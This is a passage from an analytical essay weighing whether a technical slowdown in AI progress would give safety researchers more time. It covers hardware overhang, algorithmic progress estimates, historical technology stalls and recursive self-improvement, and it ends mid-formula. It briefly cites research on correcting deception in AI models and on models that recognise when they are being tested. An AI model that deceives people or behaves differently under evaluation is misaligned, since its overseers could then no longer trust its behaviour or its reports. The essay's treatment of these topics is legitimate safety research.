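A technical slowdown preserves a careful developer's lead only if its followers slow down as well. Suppose a company is six months ahead and everyone's progress slows by half. Its nearest rival now needs a year to reach the company's present position, so the company has twice as long to work on safety before it falls behind. If the company instead hits a limit that stops its progress, its rival keeps advancing until it reaches the same limit, and the lead disappears. Several companies are then level, which makes it harder for them to agree on restraint when progress resumes.

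The claim that a technical slowdown needs no enforcement is stronger. An international pause would need inspectors to find large data centres, which is feasible because advanced chips come from very few suppliers. Policing research into better algorithms would be much harder. Carlsmith calculates that, at the recent pace of algorithmic progress, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could in about four and a half. He thinks a large coalition could still hold AI below the most dangerous level for at least a few years. A much longer pause might require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

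A technical slowdown avoids this surveillance. It also avoids Carlsmith's biggest worry about an international pause, that whoever enforces it would gain dangerous power over everyone else. But algorithmic research can continue during a compute shortage, and better algorithms can end the slowdown just as they would undermine a pause.

People can also design a pause around the danger, which they can't do with a technical limit. 80,000 Hours describes rules under which a company keeps building until its model reaches a dangerous capability, and then has to prove that it can control the model before going further. The delay would last until the safety problem was solved, whereas a technical slowdown ends when someone finds a way around the limit, even if the safety problem remains. Carlsmith likewise prefers a series of permissions to a single long halt. Such rules could allow harmless uses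 and safety research to continue, though they would depend on tests that can't yet reliably show whether a model is safe.

A slowdown is most useful as a supplement to rules. It might give governments time to write them, and it reduces what each country gives up by agreeing to them.

### Whether safety research would make use of the time

The extra time may produce very little. Safety effort tends to grow as the danger becomes more immediate, so people may put the work off if the danger seems to recede. This is a good reason not to count every extra year as a year of safety work. The time still has value, because researchers already working on safety can finish more before the next generation of models arrives.

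Another worry is that safety researchers need more advanced models to study. For example, a model that cannot recognise a test is of little use for learning how to examine one that can. But researchers would still have existing models during a slowdown, and those models still present plenty of unsolved problems, as Anthropic's search for the cause of its incidents showed. New models would also keep arriving, only less often. The objection is stronger against a complete stop, but only once researchers have learned most of what they can learn from existing models.

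The objection that a slowdown would also slow safety research becomes more serious if AI systems do much of that research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) raised the question of whether models can speed up alignment work as they have sped up the development of their own successors. In August, Anthropic reported promising results from having Claude, its AI model, try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception. Claude found methods that improved the results for all ten without making the models less capable.

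Anthropic also tested the methods beyond the benchmarks Claude had used to develop them. The best ones did well on benchmarks Anthropic had withheld and in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. They also worked on models more than four times as large as those Claude had used during development.

In the accompanying paper, Anthropic scores each method by how much of the gap it closes between a model's original score and a perfect one. For deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would therefore reach 94 with the automated researchers and 68 with the human researchers.

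These results support the view that safety research could speed up along with AI capabilities, in which case a slowdown would hold back both, because safety researchers would have weaker AI assistants at any given date. But safety research has to be ready when AI reaches a given level of capability, and a slowdown delays that too, so each generation of automated researchers has longer to work on the problems of the next. A generation that completes 100 useful experiments a month, for example, would complete 400 if the next generation arrived after four months and 800 if it arrived after eight.

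That advantage disappears if the slowdown cuts the number of experiments per month by more than half. At 40 a month, the eight months would yield only 320. Slower growth in compute alone should not cause this, because the total supply would still be rising. It could happen if developers ran short of chips and moved them from safety research to serving paying customers.

The August results are also limited because each of the ten problems came with a way to measure success, so Claude could try a method, check the score and try again. Software can repeat this easily, which may explain part of its advantage over people. The most important failures may be ones that nobody has a good test for, like those that Anthropic's audits missed. People also have trouble judging whether an assistant has solved a problem they do not understand, particularly if they are unsure of its intentions. If automated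 research proposes solutions faster than people can check them, people will need the extra time for checking.

### What delay costs

Delay has drawbacks even when people use the time well. If safe superintelligence could cure diseases and prevent other disasters, people would die during each year of delay whom it might have saved. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that considers only the interests of people alive today. On that basis, Bostrom concludes that delays of more than a few years are generally not worthwhile, even if the initial risk from superintelligence is as high as 99%. The result depends mainly on how quickly the risk falls during the delay, and much less on its starting level.

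Carlsmith does a similar calculation but assumes that delay does less harm. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower end applies to someone who cares mostly about future generations, and the higher end to someone who cares only about people alive today. Bostrom takes the average person's yearly risk of death to be 2.5%, which would raise the required reduction to about 2.5 points, but Carlsmith considers that figure too high.

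Under all of these assumptions, a first year of extra research that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 17% would justify the delay, but a tenth year that cut it from 5% to 4.95% would not. Carlsmith expects the easiest discoveries to come early, so he favours a delay of at least a few years and is less sure about decades. He also warns that other risks may rise during a delay. Existing AI systems could make biological weapons easier to produce before defences improve, and slowing frontier development would not stop those systems from spreading.

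## Hardware overhang

How much time a slowdown ultimately gains depends largely on whether companies keep adding hardware. If they keep building data centres while their methods stop improving, whoever finds a better method can immediately run it on much more hardware than existed when progress stalled. Writers on AI risk call this a hardware overhang, or compute overhang. It is a common reason for expecting a slowdown to backfire, because a burst of progress afterwards would cancel out some of the extra time.

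### Two meanings of the term

The older meaning of "hardware overhang" is about running AI systems. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which people could divert large amounts of computing hardware to powerful AI as soon as someone develops the software. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used the term this way in an early paper on the prospects of an intelligence explosion, as did Bostrom in *Superintelligence*. If the first human-level system needs only a small part of the world's hardware, many copies of it could exist soon afterwards. If the software instead arrives while hardware is still expensive, powerful systems stay rare for a time.

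The newer meaning is about training. Zach Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, uses "overhang" to mean how much more capable leading laboratories could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by enlarging their biggest training runs. In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, he reports that he asked friends what the term meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He finds that definition useless because the hardware required depends on the method, and a good enough method would need very little.

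A technical slowdown creates a hardware overhang only if data center construction continues after training data runs out or capabilities stall. If the slowdown comes from a shortage of chips or power, laboratories have little spare compute. Continued construction would mainly let laboratories start much larger training runs immediately, but existing training methods would gain little from them until someone found a way to use the extra compute.

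Developers can run many copies of a model with or without a slowdown. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. If so, the cluster that trained it could have run more than a thousand copies. During a stall, that capacity would keep growing as long as the world's stock of chips did.

Anders Sandberg set out an early version of the argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), based on a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. If hardware limits AI progress, the first human-level system will use about as much of it as a project can afford. Few chips will be left to run extra copies, and further progress will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving beyond what human-level AI needs. Whoever then finds the missing idea can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger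 ones. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a breakthrough that is both late and gradual.

He thought software was the more likely obstacle. Computing hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. He suspected that progress needed rare insights and experiments that had to be done in sequence, so that 10,000 people working for a year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 working for ten. Over the next decade and a half, larger training runs brought large gains, which counted against this view. But if scaling broke down, AI would be back in roughly the position he described, with far more hardware available.

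### What a three-year stall would add

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 AI supercomputers and reports that the computing performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. About half of the growth came from using more chips and half from using faster ones, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold a year.

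Suppose that existing methods stop benefiting from extra compute for three years while the largest clusters keep growing at this rate. A new method that can use them then starts with

2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 16

times the compute available when the stall began. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two-thirds of the 70-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Companies might not keep building so fast for models that had stopped improving. If they held the number of chips in their largest clusters constant and only replaced old chips with new ones, growth would come from better chips alone. The performance of AI chips in general has improved by about 1.4 times a year, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite. Three years at that rate gives

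1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2.7

times the compute, or less than a quarter of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The first scenario would be expensive. Pilz and colleagues estimate that xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had $7 billion worth of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts. The hardware cost of leading systems was growing 1.9-fold a year and their power needs twofold. If those trends continued for three more years, the leading cluster would cost almost $50 billion and need 2.4 gigawatts. Few companies would spend that much on training capacity that didn't improve their models, so growth of 2.5-fold a year during a stall would require some other use for the chips.

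These figures also give a rough value for *s*, the share of the time gained that is lost to catching up later. Suppose that before the stall, the largest clusters grow 2.5-fold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, so effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. Suppose also that each 7.5-fold increase counts as one year of progress and that algorithms don't improve during the stall.

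| Yearly growth of the largest clusters during the stall | Extra compute after three years | Progress recovered at once | Share of the gained time lost (*s*) | The slowdown still helps if a later year is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 16 times | 1.4 years | 45% | 2.2 present years |
| 1.4-fold | 2.7 times | 0.5 years | 17% | 6 present years |
| None | None | None | 0% | Any value |

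The hardware therefore offsets less than half of the delay, even if construction never slows. That still cancels the benefit for someone who values a year just before dangerous systems arrive more than about twice as much as a year now. The table excludes the new method's gains over the old one on the same hardware, and these gains could be small or very large.

The number of AI copies people can run depends more on the total stock of chips than on the size of the largest cluster. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's installed AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. At that pace, it would grow about 35-fold in three years, so the number of copies people could run would grow faster than the largest training run.

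### When progress can catch up

A laboratory that stops enlarging its training runs and later resumes may not catch up to the path it would otherwise have followed, even with more compute. Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of such a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve and the laboratory jumps back to it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so the laboratory never makes up a three-year delay. He thinks the truth lies between the two but doesn't know where.

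He suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with the same amount of compute in 2018. If it would have been only a little weaker, GPT-4's capabilities came mostly from compute, and catching up should be easy. If it would have been much weaker, the research done in the meantime was essential, and a stockpile of chips could not have replaced it. He also asks whether a laboratory could do a training run of 10^28 FLOP, about 500 times the size of GPT-4's, without wasting much of the compute.

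AI progress also helps produce further progress, because better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, speed up research and produce useful data. A developer would gain less from these effects during a three-year stall than during three years of steady progress, so Stein-Perlman considers a full return to the old path even less realistic.

A legal cap on training compute could end suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it for fear of a rival country's progress. Stein-Perlman therefore suggests planning for the end of a cap, perhaps by raising it gradually. If a new method ends a technical stall, no law makes the increase in compute gradual, and the developer that finds the method decides how quickly to scale it up.

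Maxime Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* looks at what happens next, once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI. He divides capability into three parts:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Investment is the money spent on training. Hardware efficiency is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and software efficiency is the capability gained per FLOP. The logarithms are to base 10, so each unit is a factor of ten. Each part can improve only so far, and Riché calls the room left for improvement its overhang. Explosive growth begins when the total reaches 36, which represents a system that can do roughly 90% of cognitive work.

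Because that threshold is fixed, a world that uses more of one overhang before reaching it must use less of the others. If companies reach it by spending heavily on large clusters, their software will be less efficient at that point, leaving more improvements that AI researchers can find quickly. In Riché's model, software has the largest overhang and the fastest rate of use, whereas spending more on compute requires building a supercomputer, which he estimates takes 15 months.

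Larger clusters can also run more copies of an AI researcher. Under the Chinchilla recipe, 100 times the investment pays for a model ten times larger. Each copy needs ten times the compute to run, but the cluster is 100 times larger, so it can run ten times as many copies. Riché assumes that research output grows with the square root of the number of copies, because identical researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ten times the copies would then produce about three times the research.

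Riché tested what happens if companies use up the investment overhang three times as fast before the threshold. The peak speed of the later growth rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year when he left out the effect of extra copies, and from 24 to 52 when he included it. He set several values arbitrarily and warns readers to focus on the relative changes, about 10% without the effect and more than a doubling with it, rather than the absolute speeds.

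Under the model, the three-year stall is concerning for a reason beyond the initial burst. Sixteen times the compute adds 1.2 units of capability, so AI could reach the threshold with software 16 times less efficient than it would otherwise need. AI systems would then make the remaining improvements after the threshold, instead of people making them before it. At the recent pace of algorithmic progress, those improvements amount to about two and a half years' worth.

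The result assumes that algorithms improve gradually from a fixed supply of possible improvements. A breakdown of scaling might instead end with one large improvement that uses up much of that supply, leaving less for later. A commenter also objected to treating the investment overhang as fixed, since it doubles every couple of years as spending on AI chips grows. Riché acknowledges that the model ignores many other effects, including the safety research people would do in the extra time. The model gives a reason to expect faster growth at the end of a delayed path, but it can't show that the delay would be a mistake.

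### What happened with other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for a technology whose progress had stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while an important input kept improving. If the overhang argument is right, progress should have returned quickly towards its old trend once it resumed.

He examined several hundred graphs from the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, most of which record a technology's cost and production over time, and from 21 AI Impacts case studies of sudden technological progress. He looked for a clear trend followed by a pause, rapid growth and a return to the trend, and investigated the cause wherever he found this pattern. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

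The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Nobody broke it again until 1947, and there was no significant further progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963, and the record then rose very quickly for two years, but it did not quite reach the earlier trend before progress paused again. Heninger notes that record attempts cost at most tens of millions of dollars. Someone might have used a jet engine sooner if more had been at stake.

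Prohibition looked like a promising case because the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. Heninger could not find comparable data on production costs before and after. But Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Nuclear power offers a different kind of evidence. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope to cut costs about tenfold, roughly back to 1960s levels. If they believed in a full overhang, they would expect costs to fall about a millionfold, to where the old trend would have brought them by now.

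Heninger found no clear example of an overhang after a halt imposed from outside. He concludes that overhang remains plausible for AI but should not be the default expectation, and that progress after a temporary ban would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. One of his explanations is that governments rarely remove restrictions completely. Scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, and replaced the suspension a year later with strict guidelines. This explanation doesn't apply to a technical stall, which involves no legal restrictions. His other explanations apply to both kinds of slowdown. Investors and researchers leave a field that no longer looks promising, and lower demand slows improvement in hardware.

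Some of the most relevant evidence is in the cases Heninger set aside because their causes were internal. Optical fibre, measured by the amount of data a cable carries multiplied by the distance, best matched the shape he was looking for. Each generation of cable improved quickly and then levelled off until engineers changed the design. Most new generations needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once. Progress paused until all three were ready, and then performance rose rapidly to the old trend. Particle accelerators developed similarly. Their record collision energies followed three S-shaped curves, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010, as physicists exhausted one set of designs and found another.

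A breakdown of AI scaling would resemble these cases more than it would resemble a ban. They show that a technology can stall when its existing methods reach their limits and then quickly make up the lost ground. But in Heninger's account, the fast growth came from new designs, not from a stockpile of unused equipment. The cases therefore support the idea that a burst can follow a technical stall, but they don't show that an overhang makes the burst bigger.

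The burst of progress in optical fibre was also limited. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found that no single jump in fibre performance between 1975 and 2000 exceeded ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts has since warned that the page contains errors but thinks this conclusion is probably still correct.

These two technologies also do not show how often internal stalls end in a burst, because Heninger was not trying to count them. Many of his graphs contained pauses followed by similar or slower growth. The sudden jumps he did see were more likely to follow accelerating growth than a pause. Based on the historical record, a burst after a technical stall is therefore possible but probably not typical.

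None of the examples combines an internal stall with a large stockpile of a general-purpose input. AI's recent past comes closer to having such a stockpile. Second Thoughts describes the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as an overhang. Manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, that could also train language models. Factories could easily switch to new designs, and vast amounts of digital text were available. As with jet engines, other customers had paid for improvements to the chips.

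### Whether the chips would be available

AI companies are now a major market for advanced chips, so they can't rely on other customers in the same way. Heninger points out that graphics chip makers sell many of their chips for AI, and that TPUs, Google's specialised processors, have no other use. If AI stalled, chips would probably improve more slowly. Even an estimate of 1.4-fold growth a year might then be too high, since it reflects a period of strong demand.

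This objection is strongest if the stall also causes spending to collapse. If existing models remained useful, people would keep buying chips to run them. Companies may also have built too much before the stall begins. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the nineteenth-century canal and railway booms ended with substantial overcapacity. *The AI investment race*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that competition leads AI companies to invest about 50% more than is socially efficient and exposes them to fire sales of specialised hardware in a bust. A bust would stop new purchases, but it would also make existing chips cheap for anyone with a better method.

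In 2026, though, there was little sign of idle chips that a new training method could use. Second Thoughts reports that demand for chips was growing faster than supply as people set AI agents to work for minutes or hours at a time. Rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips, which had been falling, had begun to rise steeply.

Companies could still switch chips from other uses to training. A company that used a quarter of its computing power for training could quadruple its training compute by suspending everything else. It would lose revenue and anger its customers, but it might accept that for a few months in return for a large lead. Switching could be difficult because large training runs need many chips working closely together, and a company's other chips may be spread across distant sites. Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push companies towards training across several locations,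 which would make these chips easier to use. On balance, demand for running models probably makes an overhang larger, because it keeps companies building computing capacity during a stall, and most of that capacity can later be used for training.

AI chips age quickly and have usually been assumed to stay useful for three to five years. If a company doubled its purchases every year and then bought nothing for three years, and its chips lasted four years, only about half of the chips it had when it stopped buying would still be in service. Each of those would be little more than a third as fast as a new one. The recent rise in H100 prices shows that owners keep old chips longer when demand is strong, but demand might be weak after a stall. A stockpile therefore keeps its value only with continued spending, and a long stall without that spending would produce no overhang.

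A developer with a new method and plenty of chips would also lack experience using them together. Stein-Perlman expects a 10^28 FLOP training run to go better if the laboratory did a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier, though he does not know by how much. Epoch AI notes that the second phase of Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so overestimating the returns on a much larger system would be extremely costly. A company would therefore have good reason to test a new method in stages before giving it a whole cluster, and even more reason to do so before building a larger one.

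But with the chips already in place, each stage could be short. Suppose researchers have tested a method at 10^24 FLOP and the largest cluster can support a run of 10^27. The three remaining tenfold steps would take nine months at three months each. If the clusters had to grow for every step, at 2.5-fold a year, the same increase would take about seven and a half years. Most of the gap between the tested scale and the largest possible run would exist without any slowdown, because new methods start small and large clusters already exist. In the faster-growing scenario, the stall would account for 1.2 of the three steps, or between three and four of the nine months. Safety researchers would have models to study at every stage, but only a few months with each, and less if the developer skipped a stage to stay ahead of a rival.

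## Sudden algorithmic advances

Spare hardware can produce a burst of progress only if someone finds a method that uses it. A new method would also improve results on the same hardware, possibly by more than the extra chips would. Whether a stall makes such a discovery more likely depends on how methods have improved in the past, and researchers disagree even about how fast they have improved.

### How fast methods improve

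Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute developers need to get the same result. If new methods need only a third of the compute, that is a threefold improvement. Most estimates include gains from better training data as well as from better algorithms.

One way to estimate the rate is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a line through them. Another is to fit a formula to many models at once, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did. It started from the Chinchilla formula, which predicts error from the number of parameters N and training tokens D, and let both become more effective each year:

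N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates p and q measure how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. If q were 0.35, for example, a token would be about twice as effective after two years. Using models from 2012 to 2023, the study found that the pretraining compute needed for a given result fell each year to about a third of its previous level.

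Later estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models that had taken different tests on a single scale and estimated about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, fitted trend lines to the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. The median trend was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. Anson Ho, who worked on the first two studies, now guesses tenfold a year for all stages of training, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

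| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly improvement | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Anson Ho's own guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with known results, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (forecast for the next year) |

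MIRI's figure is high partly because catching up is easier than leading. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% of the compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce a known result, but it doesn't help anyone surpass the best existing model. MIRI's rate is therefore a better guide to how soon rivals could copy a breakthrough than to how soon someone will make one.

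The ranges are wide because developers have disclosed compute figures for few recent models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extending that comparison over a year would imply that methods improve 5^12-fold, or about 244 million times. Estimates also depend on the choice of performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach a difficult target, so better algorithms then seem to explain nearly all the progress.

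The rate at which methods improve determines how much progress would continue during a slowdown in compute growth. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, methods account for 44% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If methods improve tenfold, they account for 62%. If compute stopped growing and research on methods carried on as before, progress would continue at about 44% of its old pace in the first case and 62% in the second.

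### Gains that appear only at scale

Research on methods might not continue as before. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten, and others they found in the literature contributed less than another factor of ten. They could therefore explain less than a hundredfold improvement on small models.

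Much of the remainder may come from changes that become more valuable as compute grows. The largest was the move from LSTMs, which process text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold gain. Switching from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's multiplies that by 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold. The switches to transformers and to Chinchilla's recipe, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

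Developers can therefore appear to make algorithmic progress without inventing anything. Suppose a company adopted the transformer in 2017 and afterwards only trained larger models. Measured against an LSTM, its methods would seem to improve every year because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, even though the company still used its 2017 design. If compute stopped growing, the apparent progress would stop.

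The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTMs with less than 10^17, so their figures for 2023 extrapolate the trend across about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that changes in the slope of the scaling curves had contributed little to progress, but compute and time rose together in its data, which makes their effects hard to separate. Epoch AI notes that models' abilities kept improving in a year when training compute barely grew, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

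The small model nanochat provides a rough check. It matches GPT-2 but costs $73 to train, while OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from better data. He stresses that this breakdown is a guess and that he has never trained a language model. Excluding hardware, the saving is a hundredfold in seven years, or slightly less than twofold a year, and none of it required a larger model. If that rate is about right, better methods alone would sustain about a third of the old pace.

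The most extreme possibility appears in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, as a simple formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

With training compute (T) fixed at 100, improving the quality of the algorithms (A) from 10 to 100 raises capability (C) from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving it further achieves nothing. If researchers still pushed A to 200 while compute was stalled, doubling compute afterwards would raise C to 40,000. Better algorithms would have piled up unused, much as chips do in a hardware overhang. But researchers would have little reason to look for methods they could not use, and no way to test them.

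### Whether scarcity would produce better methods

Some people expect a limit on compute to make researchers more inventive. In a debate about capping training compute, one critic argued that laboratories neglect efficiency because they can get results by spending more. If researchers knew they would have no more compute for years, the critic argued, they would look for fundamentally better methods, some of which would also work at larger scales. When compute became available again, AI could end up more capable than if compute had kept growing. The critic's examples included RWKV, an alternative to the transformer that promised cheaper inference but that the leading laboratories had not adopted.

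A supporter of caps replied that laboratories already have strong incentives to look for such methods. A cap would backfire in this way only if searching for efficiency were a better way to find methods that scale than searching for them directly, and if laboratories were neglecting it. The critic answered that companies pay researchers to find modest improvements that will probably work rather than radical ones that will probably fail. Neither side had evidence from inside a laboratory.

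Evidence from past improvements mostly favors the supporter of caps. Transformers had a much smaller advantage on small models, so researchers short of compute might have undervalued them. A researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 has also described many ideas that looked good at small scale but failed at large scale. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that shortages push people into hand-made adjustments with no lasting value, and that most past innovations would not have happened if compute had stayed expensive. Cunningham and colleagues are more open to the critic's view. They suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected large runs, and that a long shortage would direct them towards methods suited to small ones.

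Whether a slowdown makes sudden algorithmic advances more likely depends on its cause. A shortage of chips would limit experiments, including the large ones needed to find out whether a method scales. If larger training runs stopped producing worthwhile gains while chips remained plentiful, researchers would have a strong motive to look for new methods and the chips to test them. Cancelling final training runs would free little compute for this work. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, these runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so moving that compute to experiments would increase the compute for them by about 11%. The larger increase would come from new chips that companies no longer needed for bigger training runs.

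Incentives and resources still don't guarantee that researchers will find better algorithms. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) surveyed standard computing algorithms and found that researchers had discovered 23 new algorithm families in the 1970s and improved 34% of those already known. Both rates fell in later decades, even though computers became far more powerful. Some algorithms may already have been optimal, and in other families researchers may have found the easy improvements first.

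### How often technologies jump

The most systematic evidence on sudden advances is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and counts jumps of over ten years as substantial and over 100 as large. Of the 38 trends it examined in 21 case studies, 20 had at least one substantial jump and 15 had a large one. In 1957, for example, the first intercontinental missile increased the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic by about as much as 500 years of progress at the earlier rate.

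AI Impacts chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures don't mean that half of all technologies jump. One invention can also affect many related trends, so Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, prefers to count events. She reports ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once and five that clearly brought between ten and 100 years. Finding only 15 clear events in a search aimed at such jumps suggests that large jumps happen but are rare.

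AI progresses so quickly that a jump much smaller than ten years of progress could matter. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, ten years of progress is a 59,000-fold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels, which is about four years of progress at that rate. The transformer would therefore not have counted as a substantial jump even if it had arrived in a day, though it was the most important design change in recent language models.

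An advance of that size could still undo a long delay. In the earlier example of a three-year stall, each 7.5-fold increase in effective compute counted as one year of progress, so a 77-fold gain is worth 2.2 years. Added to the 1.4 years from continued hardware growth, that would more than make up for the stall. But it would cancel the delay only if the stall had made the discovery happen sooner. If someone would have found the method on the same date without a stall, that world would have had both the method and three years of ordinary progress.

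### A much simpler design

Byrnes expects a far larger jump. He thinks a different kind of AI will eventually replace language models, and that it will learn without large training datasets and need very little compute to reach human-level ability. Researchers could then learn from one experiment and quickly run another, without waiting months for a training run. The efficiency of the human mind is again some reason to think such a design is possible.

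How suddenly a new approach would lead to superintelligence depends on an older disagreement about how much machine learning approaches can be refined. On one view, researchers who settle on an approach soon get close to the best results it can give with the available data and hardware. On the other, every approach leaves room for thousands of small improvements that together make it many times more efficient but take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes holds the first view and estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. If the first view also held for a new approach, its first working version would already be close to full strength, and society would have little time between that version and superintelligence.

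Byrnes does not consider the history of language models strong evidence for this. That history shows that a few design changes can matter more than many refinements, which fits his view. But the most important of those changes became more valuable with more compute, whereas he expects a design that needs hardly any. Researchers also took two years to correct Kaplan's recipe, though Byrnes replies that the error mattered little until training runs became very large. Epoch AI also asks why nobody has found an easy way to get much more from the same compute, if one exists.

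A stall in scaling might help someone find a design that runs on modest hardware, by sending money and researchers to neglected approaches. But such a design doesn't depend on whether large training runs succeed, so a small group could discover it while scaling was still going well. If Byrnes is right, a sudden jump is a danger with or without a slowdown.

### When AI research could offset a slowdown

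A slowdown would also matter less if AI systems did the research themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. This requires that the machines' general intelligence grows, that its growth accelerates, and that the acceleration lasts long enough to transform the world. According to a blog post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, the growth might not accelerate. Machine design may bring diminishing returns, as chess does, so that each improvement contributes less to the next.

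Cunningham and colleagues turn the disagreement into something measurable. In their main model, AI progress keeps accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, if

r × u × k > 1

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, u is the fractional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and k is the number of points AI gains when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold. The paper takes r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and k to be 6.5. The condition then holds if u is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

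A 1% improvement in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. If each point increases research effort by 15%, effort rises by about 1%, which eventually produces another 1% gain in efficiency. If each point increases effort by less than 15%, the gains shrink toward zero with each round.

The paper roughly estimates u at 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave no clear benefit. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions, but the benefit of each additional point seems to be increasing.

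AI research doesn't have to pass the threshold to offset a slowdown. If the strength of the loop, L = r × u × k, stays constant below 1, the model implies that in the long run

growth in effective compute = growth from outside inputs / (1 − L)

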